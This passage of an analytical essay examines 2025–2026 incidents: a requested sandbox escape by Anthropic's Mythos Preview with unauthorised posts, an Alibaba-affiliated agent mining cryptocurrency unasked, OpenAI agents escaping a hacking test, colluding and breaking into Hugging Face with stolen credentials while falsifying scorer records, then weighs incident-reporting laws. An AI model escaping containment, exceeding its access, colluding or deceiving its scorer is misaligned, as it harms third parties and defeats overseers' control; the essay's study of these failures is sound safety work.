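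The model did not obtain its own weights, which were on a separate system with stronger protection, and it did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems. But it was instructed only to get out and send a message, so the test provides little evidence of how well those other protections would have held.

Of the four abilities, bounding what the model could reach failed most plainly. The ability to see what happened was also weak. The researcher learned of the escape from the model's email before any monitoring system raised the alarm, and might have found out much later if the model had not sent it. Setting the aim worked for the escape and the email but not for the posts. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was unable to end the run, but ending it would not have removed what the model had already published.

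Because the model was instructed to escape, the escape is evidence of ability rather than inclination, like the copying in the self-replication tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the escape and the posts as an example of reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions, but only the posts fit that description. Anthropic's heading for the incident, "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape", is more accurate.

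The instruction to escape doesn't change whether the sandbox held. If a bank hires a locksmith to test its vault and he calls from inside it, the bank has learned that the vault can be opened. Anyone who orders an escape attempt also has a particular reason to prepare for its success, for example by monitoring the connection or adding a second barrier. The instruction counts in the model's favour, but it makes the lack of an earlier alarm harder to excuse.

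Anthropic also conceded that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it first let employees use them. Its automated tests could not easily imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. It had kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, which found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic had taken some care, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account it is doubtful that anyone there yet understood what the model could do.

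### The model that mined cryptocurrency

Nobody seems to have asked for an escape in the other case. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with Alibaba, mainly describes how the team built an AI agent called ROME. A short section on safety recounts that early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

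The team first assumed that it had a conventional security problem, either a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. The researchers compared the alert times with their own records and found that the traffic occurred while an agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the team's processors to mining. According to *Let It Flow*, the agent had not been instructed to do this and did not need to do it to complete its tasks.

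Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that alarms went off and the team stopped ROME, which makes the response sound quicker than it was. The firewall detected the traffic, but the team didn't know that an agent was causing it. The team could presumably have shut down its own servers at any time, but it had no particular reason to stop the agent until it had traced the traffic. The sandboxes were supposed to limit network access but did not prevent the connection, and if the team's account is right, it had also lost control of the agent's aim.

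The account is open to doubt. The opening post of an online discussion, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed that the model had mined cryptocurrency because it thought money would help with its task, but *Let It Flow* gives no such motive. Others suggested that an employee, an outside attacker or one of the larger models that produced ROME's training examples might have been responsible. One commenter quoted a follow-up attributed to Alibaba, according to which the model was investigating unusually heavy processor use on a server and "decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner" to create a suspicious process to examine.

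If the follow-up is genuine, the mining was a misguided attempt at a security task, which is much less alarming than an agent seeking money for its own purposes. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Let It Flow* that the behaviour was unrelated to what the prompts requested, and it doesn't account for the connection to an outside machine. As with Mythos, the instructions matter a great deal for judging the model's motives but much less for judging the team's control, because the agent used the network and processors in ways the team had meant to prevent.

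The team responded by building training examples in which an agent faces a tempting but dangerous shortcut and takes the safe route. That may improve how the model pursues its aims, but it would not have helped the team recognise the source of the traffic sooner.

### Whether an unmonitored system was under control

An off switch is useful only to someone who knows of a reason to press it. An unmonitored agent is under control, like the thermostat, while it stays inside a boundary that holds. Once it gets past the boundary, people control it only if they would learn of the problem in time to act. An alert on an engineer's screen meets that requirement, and a log that somebody is due to read the same afternoon might too. If the engineer ignored the alert, the company had control and did not use it. If no sign would have reached anyone until the damage was done, people could not reliably stop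 the agent, so they had lost control of it for that period even though the switch worked.

A company can lose control of its agents by choosing not to monitor them. A critic might object that OpenAI had the means to control the agents in its July tests, since it could have monitored them as it already did with many of its training runs. But this shows only that OpenAI could have had control of those agents. Similarly, a lifeguard whose chair is behind a pillar can't see the swimmers, even if the pool owner could have put the chair somewhere with a view of the water. The owner's choice of where to put the chair caused the problem, and it is also a reason to suspect negligence.

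OpenAI therefore still had the means to stop its agents on June 27 and failed to use them. By July 11, when agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, it had lost control of them, and this lasted until it noticed. Anthropic's loss of control over Mythos Preview was much smaller. It lasted from the escape until the email arrived, and the harm seems to have been limited to the posts. The Alibaba-affiliated team's case is harder to classify, because the team had the alerts but misread them. If a competent team would have suspected the agent after the first alert, then this team had control and used it badly. But few teams would have suspected the agent in 2025, so this was more probably a brief loss of control.

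## Tests for telling the two apart, applied to the cases

Four tests help to separate loss of control from negligence in a particular incident.

- **Security:** would reasonable security have prevented the event, with the same model?
- **Behaviour:** would a better-behaved model have stayed within its limits, with the same security?
- **Warnings:** did the developer have reason to expect something like this?
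- **Stopping:** could people still stop the system once it had gone wrong?

The security and warnings tests concern the developer's care, and the stopping test concerns control. The behaviour test measures how much the model contributed, which is not part of either definition. People can lose control of a program that has no aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives the example of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in 1988 released a self-copying program to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread so fast that it halted about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Morris had lost control of the program, though it ran as he had coded it.

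Two of the tests are useful only with limits. Almost every incident could have been prevented by some precaution, since the developer could always have chosen not to run the model. A precaution should count as reasonable only if the developer could have known of it and afforded it at the time, and the work would still have been worth doing. Checking for an open internet connection meets these conditions, but leaving the hacking filters on during a hacking test does not, because it would defeat the purpose of the test.

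Similarly, a model that refuses every task will never leave a sandbox, so the comparison must be with a model that attempts the same task and stops where a conscientious person would. Probably no developer had such a model in July 2026. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, which was built to provoke bad behaviour, even the best of the eight models did something severely harmful in 12% of runs. The behaviour test can therefore show that a model's conduct contributed to the harm without showing that a safer model was available.

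### The verdicts

| Test | LLaMA leak (2023) | Claude incidents (2026) | OpenAI break-in (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reasonable security have prevented it? | Only if Meta had kept the files to itself, which it may not have needed to do | Yes, by checking that the test machines were offline | Very probably, by monitoring the agents or acting on earlier alerts |
| Would a better-behaved model have stayed within limits? | No, the files would have leaked anyway | Yes, for most of the harm | Yes |
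| Had there been warnings? | Only the obvious risk that a recipient would share the files | Yes, in records that nobody had examined | Yes, including alerts that staff investigated |
| Could people still stop it? | Nobody could recall the copies, but each user could switch off their own | In principle, but nobody was watching | Yes on June 27, but not in practice during the attack on Hugging Face |

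The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the easiest to classify, because the model did nothing. Meta could have kept the files on its own servers and given researchers remote access, but they could not then have examined or altered the weights. Whether Meta was careless depends on how dangerous the model was. The stopping test gives a mixed result, because Meta permanently lost control of the copies but, as far as anyone knows, no copy was running without a person in charge of it. Even supporters of open models accept that developers lose control of weights they publish. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a letter from a coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia, which says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

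In the Claude incidents, security was clearly at fault, because one simple check would have kept the models offline. The models' behaviour was almost as clearly at fault. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and carried on, where a conscientious tester would have stopped. The January model's behaviour was more excusable, since faulty software kept it in a run that it had tried to leave, but it could have waited instead of breaking into a stranger's machine. Anthropic could have ended any of the runs, but nobody was watching, so it lost control of them for hours at a time.

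The blogger ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, accused Anthropic of "the same negligence as OpenAI" because its models also ran without their standard safeguards. The missing filters are a poor basis for that accusation, because both companies had a good reason to switch them off. The unchecked connection is a better one. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, since its staff had investigated alerts about the agents they were testing, whereas Anthropic's warning went unread in a transcript.

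OpenAI's security can still be judged even though the agents used flaws that nobody knew about, because a developer can notice agents using a flaw without already knowing about it. Zack Korman told Booth that live monitoring is commonplace even outside the leading AI companies and that failing to watch a hacking test closely is "irresponsible". Korman runs a company that sells oversight of AI agents, but Stephen Casper of Harvard has made a similar point. In a separate post on long-running tasks, OpenAI had announced monitoring that judges an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Casper said that this should be standard and that he was surprised OpenAI had not had it before.

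The few agents that refused to join the attack show that better behaviour was possible under the same security. However, in OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software from its products made break-ins much rarer without any change to the network or the weights. OpenAI had left out a precaution that also makes a model behave better, so a single omission can count under both tests.

OpenAI stopped the runs within hours of starting to investigate the July 19 alert. It says it is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company "quickly and conclusively", which suggests that its earlier methods were slower or less certain.

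### How specific the warnings were

Almost every accident looks predictable afterwards, so the warnings test depends on how closely a warning matched what happened. General warnings about AI agents were common by the summer of 2026. METR had documented 44 cases of leading companies' agents going against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that his group had published work on preventing sandbox escapes the year before, and that some people had dismissed the danger as science fiction. A developer might have believed that in good faith in 2025, but it would have been strange for OpenAI to believe it in July 2026, when its own models had already broken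 out of sandboxes, as an employee told Booth.

Other warnings concerned the test itself. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, quotes ExploitGym's creators as saying that agents "frequently" got in through a flaw other than the one provided. He also cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI of a possible "breakaway hacking incident", and that some staff were not surprised when one occurred.

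OpenAI's own records contained a closer match. On May 13, an agent in training used a Hugging Face credential exposed online to look for a missing file. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work found six more credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack, and it hasn't disclosed whether anyone noticed at the time. But in July the agents again began with exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users.

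General warnings were a reason to build a stronger sandbox and watch it, but the alerts of June 27 and July 5 called for stopping a particular set of tests until somebody understood what the agents were doing. Ignoring alerts like these is much harder to defend than ignoring a general warning, because acting on them doesn't require anyone to predict the future.

### The dispute over "rogue" and "loss of control"

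Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to both terms. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, she wrote that using them confuses autonomy with faulty reward functions, in a system working on a task "it was directed and given access to do". In an interview published by the institute, she said that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident, and that talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look unstoppable. Newport agrees that there was no rogue agent. In his view, such systems are built to break into servers in these tests, and the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) reprinted remarks by Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who pointed out that switching off safeguards is a human decision and said that the AI had followed its instructions.

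Their case on security is strong. "Perfectly" may be too much to ask of any software barrier, but Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, also told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to physically isolate the test from the outside world.

Khlaaf, Newport and Cools described the task before METR published its findings in August, and their description has held up less well. METR found that the instructions allowed only one specified flaw, and that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. OpenAI also hadn't given the agents access to Hugging Face, which they entered with other people's credentials. The agents therefore did not follow their instructions, even if OpenAI should have supervised them.

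Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research is willing to use the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals. He told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, emphasises that OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for several days. It adds that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them.

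Part of this disagreement is only about the word "rogue", which is of little use in an investigation because it can mean malice, disobedience or escape. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told the same magazine that the model had not gone rogue, because it had cheated to do something it was asked to do. Hobbhahn describes nearly the same conduct and calls it rogue. Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July agents don't meet that definition, since the models were running on OpenAI's machines and METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

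The term "loss of control" is easier to defend. In its broad sense it does not imply autonomy or intent, and it describes OpenAI's situation for about a week in July. Khlaaf's objection applies to people who use the phrase as though it described the model's character.

Her worry that such language will lead readers and investigators to excuse companies is reasonable, but the facts don't excuse them. A company that says its models can break out of an ordinary sandbox has also admitted that it needed a better one. David Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, drew this lesson when he said that assumptions about containment should be much stronger than assumptions about "model obedience". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that no malevolent person was using the AI, which Khlaaf's account tends to obscure. "The AI itself was the attacker", he wrote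 in a post that Common Dreams quoted. A developer that plans only for human attackers would be unprepared for such an attack.

### Wrong ends and wrong means

ndurner takes up another commentator's distinction between models with the wrong ends and models that use the wrong means. A model with the wrong ends pursues something that nobody assigned to it, such as its own survival. A model that uses the wrong means pursues the assigned result by forbidden routes. According to this view, OpenAI's agents were misaligned only in their means, because they were on the loose for days and, as far as anyone knew in July, looked only for test answers.

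The researcher Herbie Bradley, whom ndurner also cites, was further reassured by the absence of instrumental convergence. This is the tendency, which some theorists expect in capable agents, to acquire resources, preserve themselves and resist correction because doing so is useful for almost any goal.

The evidence published in August is less clear-cut. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, which looks like a mild form of resource-seeking. Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks. One agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, so that others could learn about the scorer. It reasoned that its own chances were probably already ruined: "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had not assigned it the goal of helping other agents cheat. Even so, these agents were collecting tools to pass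 a test, and OpenAI has not reported that any of them resisted shutdown.

A more basic difficulty is that the verdict depends on how we describe the goal the agents were assigned. If the goal was a passing score, they pursued it by the wrong means. If it was to turn a particular flaw into a working attack, many of them had given up on it and were trying to look as though they had achieved it. Reward hacking nearly always allows both descriptions, because it exploits the gap between a score and what the score is supposed to measure.

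Wrong means are not necessarily less dangerous than wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten compares the July agents with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into paperclips. That AI was also "only doing what it was told". The comparison shows that a harmless assignment doesn't guarantee a harmless outcome, but it is not evidence of how far a real model would go.

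Evidence that a model used the wrong means points more strongly to negligence than evidence that it had a hidden aim, because a careful developer should expect reward hacking but might be surprised by a hidden aim. As ndurner notes, OpenAI described an early case of reward hacking in 2016, in which an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explained the July break-in by a general rule that models will use any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise (summarised in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*). Khlaaf's phrase "faulty reward functions" therefore supports her claim that OpenAI was responsible, because OpenAI designed the training. But faulty reward functions are also a main cause of misalignment, so blaming one is not an alternative to saying that the model misbehaved.

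### How OpenAI described its failure

How a company describes an incident can influence which failing people notice. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Klonick (2026) identified three explanations circulating in July. Some people thought the break-in happened because OpenAI's models were wonderfully good, others because the models were frighteningly good, and a third group because the people running them were bad at their jobs.

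Klonick argues that OpenAI avoided the third explanation in its first statement. The statement described models so capable and determined that they got out, rather than negligence or a badly built sandbox. She calls it an apology that doubles as an advertisement. She also borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value and so helps to promote them.

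OpenAI had a motive to emphasize the danger, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report an observation by John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, that investors hear the company's stories about danger as stories about power. But a self-serving account can still be accurate. Klonick accepts that the break-in was real and that OpenAI did not stage it, and METR later read the transcripts and confirmed that the agents had done remarkable things. Platformer doubts that the publicity could be worth the damage to OpenAI of appearing unable to control its own product.

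Her explanation also has a weakness. She writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", which describes the Claude incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents had to find new flaws to get online, and when OpenAI closed one route they found another. The August reports strengthen her case in another way, though. By July 5 OpenAI knew that agents could break out through this particular route, and two days later it resumed testing with the route better secured.

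OpenAI's technical report was more candid about the missing safeguards than the July statement was, but it still presented the event as the first known attack by an "automated agent collective" acting without authorisation. That emphasis affects what people try to fix. Klonick objects that a compulsory kill switch, which two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's announcement, is a remedy for machines too powerful to stop. In July, OpenAI was able to stop its agents, but nobody there knew it was necessary.

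### Normal accidents

There may be incidents for which no particular person deserves blame. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will eventually fail however well people manage them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand in time. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene.

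At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called accidents like this "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He also thought extra safety devices could make matters worse, since each adds new ways for parts to interact.

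The Foundation for American Innovation applies Perrow's idea to the events of July 2026. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing them to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Perrow's point about complexity fits well. Artifactory was partly a safety measure, but the agents used it both to communicate and to get out. Training agents to work together also had a side effect, since some kept cooperating in tests where OpenAI meant them to work alone.

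Tight coupling is a poor description of this case. The agents moved fast once they had a foothold in Hugging Face's systems, but the whole sequence lasted from May to July and included an alert, an outage and a pause in testing. OpenAI had weeks to make decisions, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes for some of theirs. OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of harm, though not the route the agents took. According to its technical report, the sandbox controls were there to address risks that included "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity".

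Perrow's theory helps even less with the Claude incidents. He distinguished between accidents that arise from the whole system and those that follow from the failure of one part, and a connection that neither company checked is a failure of one part.

Even a true normal accident leaves a decision to examine, because somebody chose to run the system. Perrow wanted societies to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies whose accidents they could neither prevent nor tolerate. The Foundation for American Innovation is more optimistic, arguing that a mild accident can be worth the harm it causes if people learn from it. The Morris worm led to the creation of a national team for responding to computer emergencies. But a Cornell commission also judged Morris himself, concluding that he had probably not intended the chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. It conceded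 that programmers at the time had no clear security norms. Similarly, if escapes are inevitable when thousands of capable agents share a service, whoever launched them with so little supervision needs to defend that decision.

### When better security and a better model would each have been enough

The Claude incidents and the OpenAI break-in both meet the security test and the behaviour test, as one should expect when harm requires two failings together. If an agent does damage only when its sandbox is inadequate and it is willing to leave, then correcting either failing prevents the damage, so both tests are met. It therefore makes no sense to ask which failing was the real cause.

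Both tests can also give the answer "no" when both failings are real and each is enough to cause the harm. Suppose an agent with legitimate access to a customer's files publishes them on the same night that a thief steals and publishes them through a connection the company left open. Better security would not have kept the files private, because the agent would still have published them, and a better agent would not have kept them private either, because of the thief.

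When both answers are "yes", an investigator can often still divide the harm by stages. The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 could reach a real company, but not why it deleted a user's account there after recognising that the company was real. If the model had stopped at that point, the intrusion would have been much smaller. The stages of the OpenAI case have known dates, so an investigator can ask how much harm staff could have prevented by acting on June 27, and how much they could still have prevented by July 19.

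An investigator could also establish how long the loss of control lasted without deciding whether anyone had been careless. It lasted hours in each Claude run and about a week at OpenAI.

The two failures also need different repairs. Closing a route out of a sandbox protects against any model or human intruder that might use it, but it doesn't change how the model behaves on its next task. Retraining the model should improve its behavior wherever it is used, but it leaves the route open for the next model. A developer that treats loss of control and negligence as alternatives is likely to make only one of these repairs.

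Carelessness is also easier to prove in containing a model than in training it. Checking a connection and watching a test are established practices, so a court can compare what the company did with what others do, but training has no such benchmark. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said the field was "still nowhere near solving this misalignment problem", and Mickens thinks even the leading companies can't guarantee aligned behaviour in every situation. A developer may therefore be blameless for failing to produce a perfectly behaved model. But if it knows nobody can produce one, it has less excuse for running its models in a sandbox that is safe only if they behave.

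## How incident-reporting laws classify the two

A developer that has to report an incident to a government must classify it within days, usually before anyone knows its cause. The main rules are in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice. All three cover both models that escape control and weights that unauthorized people obtain, but they differ widely in how much harm must occur before a developer has to report.

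### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains two definitions that press coverage has tended to merge.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

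- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident," only one of which requires catastrophic harm.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | OpenAI break-in | Claude incidents |
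|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights | Death or bodily injury | No, the weights stayed put | No, the weights stayed put |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, far too small | No, far too small |
| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost for about a week, but no known injury | Control lost for hours, but no known injury |
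| The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No reported deception of Anthropic |

SB 53's first kind of incident applies no matter who or what moves the weights, whether a thief or the model itself. Loss of control is a separate kind, which SB 53 doesn't define. In July, OpenAI lost control in the broad sense of the term, but not in the narrow sense used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The difference has had no legal effect so far because nobody was hurt. If the agents had altered a hospital's records and injured one patient, the choice of definition could have determined whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

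The break-in involved two of the types of conduct described under "catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. The break-in fell outside the definition only because it did not cause enough damage.

The deception clause is the hardest to apply. Some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their records, apparently to fool the automatic scorer. The clause exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exemption probably doesn't help OpenAI. The company could reply that a scorer measures performance and is not a form of control or monitoring, and that a few crude false entries are weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so it doesn't apply when a model breaks through a barrier without deceiving anyone,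 or when it deceives a stranger, as Mythos 5 did in the British test.

Under the California and New York laws, a single injury is enough to trigger some disclosure clauses, the deception clause requires no injury, and the catastrophic clause requires actual harm. Booth wrote that the laws require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That omits the first two kinds of clause and makes the catastrophic clause sound broader than it is, but it is about right in practice. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, told Booth that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

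Late amendments to SB 53 reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The law's whistleblower chapter may retain some of the earlier, broader wording, as its clause on model weights also counts damage to property. That chapter uses the definition to identify which employees the law protects, so it doesn't widen what a developer must report.

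Under California's SB 53, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to state the cause. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers have the same duty, but the law sets no penalty for them.

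The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking the framework carries the same penalty even if nobody is hurt. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. About every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California could therefore penalise OpenAI or Anthropic if its containment fell short of its own framework, without anyone deciding whether an incident was reportable.

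### What New York's legislature passed and what the governor signed

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for a final version that "allows companies to hide events like this", as Booth reported.

The earlier text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set a higher threshold for catastrophe than California, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But a company also had to report smaller events if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of harm on that scale. Four kinds of event could count:

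- a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested;
- theft, accidental release, unauthorised access to or escape of the weights;
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The first describes a model's actions, and the third describes failures in the measures around it. One event could qualify under both, so a developer didn't have to choose between them.

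The OpenAI break-in fits both descriptions. The agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and the sandbox failed to keep them offline. In the Claude incidents, the models also went beyond what anyone had requested. The open connection is less clearly a failed control, because there was no technical barrier to fail. However, two companies each neglected to check the connection, which might count as an administrative failure.

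Bores is probably right about OpenAI, but his conclusion depends on the condition about increased risk. Hundreds of agents working together to break into a company without human direction seem like good evidence that a model could do much worse. A company that did not want to report could have argued that the damage was modest and that the agents were only trying to pass a test. It would have been easier to argue against reporting the Claude incidents, which were smaller, although one of them put a malicious package on 15 real systems.

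The passed version might also have applied before the attack. It required a report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. On July 5, OpenAI's staff saw signs that someone had taken over Artifactory as an administrator. If that counted as the critical failure of a control, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI could plausibly have denied that the compromise showed any risk of catastrophe. A report to the state would not have stopped the tests, but someone would have had to write down what had happened and consider how serious it could become.

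One passage in the same bill resembles the law of negligence. Harm inflicted by a human, such as a thief, counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the human's conduct was foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The bill set no such test for harm by a model acting alone. A developer with excellent security could therefore have argued that theft by a foreign state posed no risk of "critical harm" in the legal sense, but could not have made that argument if the model copied itself out.

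Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a text closer to California's. City & State New York (2025) reported that legislative leaders got some provisions restored in negotiations, including the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief. Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents. She signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the state would rewrite it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The Assembly's text of the rewrite, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word.

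| | Version the legislature passed | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Escape or theft of weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, or catastrophic damage |
| Loss of control of a model | No separate category, but autonomous behaviour and failed controls are reportable if they show increased risk | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, or catastrophic damage |
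| Deception of the developer | No separate category | Reportable without injury if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours, including on a reasonable belief | 72 hours, including on a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the shorter deadline and a new state office to enforce the law among the protections that go beyond California's. But the deadline helps only with incidents that qualify, and the July break-in qualifies in New York only if it meets the same deception clause, which is doubtful.

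The OpenAI model's break-in would not have been reportable under New York's RAISE Act in July 2026 in any case, because the law was not yet in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027. The legislature's version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, so it could have been in force by the spring of 2026. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concluded that the break-in would not have triggered reporting in California, Illinois or New York. That is the most likely reading of California's law, though its deception clause leaves some doubt.

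### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of meeting that duty, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. As set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, its deadlines depend on what happened to the victims:

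| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly, or suspects a "reasonable likelihood" that it was. Unlike in California, the company doesn't have to establish whether it had lost control of the model. Suppose an engineer carelessly orders an agent to shut down a hospital's server, the agent obeys and a patient dies. Nobody lost control of the agent and no weights moved, so SB 53 requires no report, whereas the Code requires one within ten days.

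The Code treats loss of control as a distinct risk, one of four that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its definition of loss of control mentions only sources in the model. But a longer list of possible sources for all four risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also includes poor infrastructure security, weak protection against theft and the level of human oversight. The Code also applies something like a standard of care to models. One tendency it tells developers to look for is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the model's position would have.

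The glossary uses one term, "(self-)exfiltration", for both theft and escape. It covers any transfer of weights out of secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The definition of insider threats likewise covers spies, disgruntled employees, escaping models and accidental leaks. That makes sense for a first report, because the files have got out in every case and the company may not know who or what took them.

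The Code's five-day deadline best fits the OpenAI break-in in July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the AI Act and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the European AI Office, which enforces the Act. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

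Anthropic had found its first three incidents by July 24, which would put the deadline at July 29, the day before it told the public. The deadline applies only to "serious" breaches, a term the Code does not define. Opus 4.7's deletion of a user's account might qualify, as might the intrusions by Mythos 5 and the research model. The fourth incident shows a weakness in counting the deadline from when a developer learns of a breach. The incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so the reporting period could not have started for about seven months.

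It is also somewhat unclear whether the AI Act covers models in testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question about models that escape a test environment, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the OpenAI attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on a product. The Code's commitments cover development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. If the exclusion applies, a company could be legally required to report a break-in by its product but not the same break-in by a more dangerous prototype.

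### Whether the duty to report should depend on the cause

The cases suggest that a company's first explanation is often wrong. The Alibaba-affiliated team did not suspect its own agent at first, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still revising their explanations in September. All the deadlines in the three texts would have passed by then.

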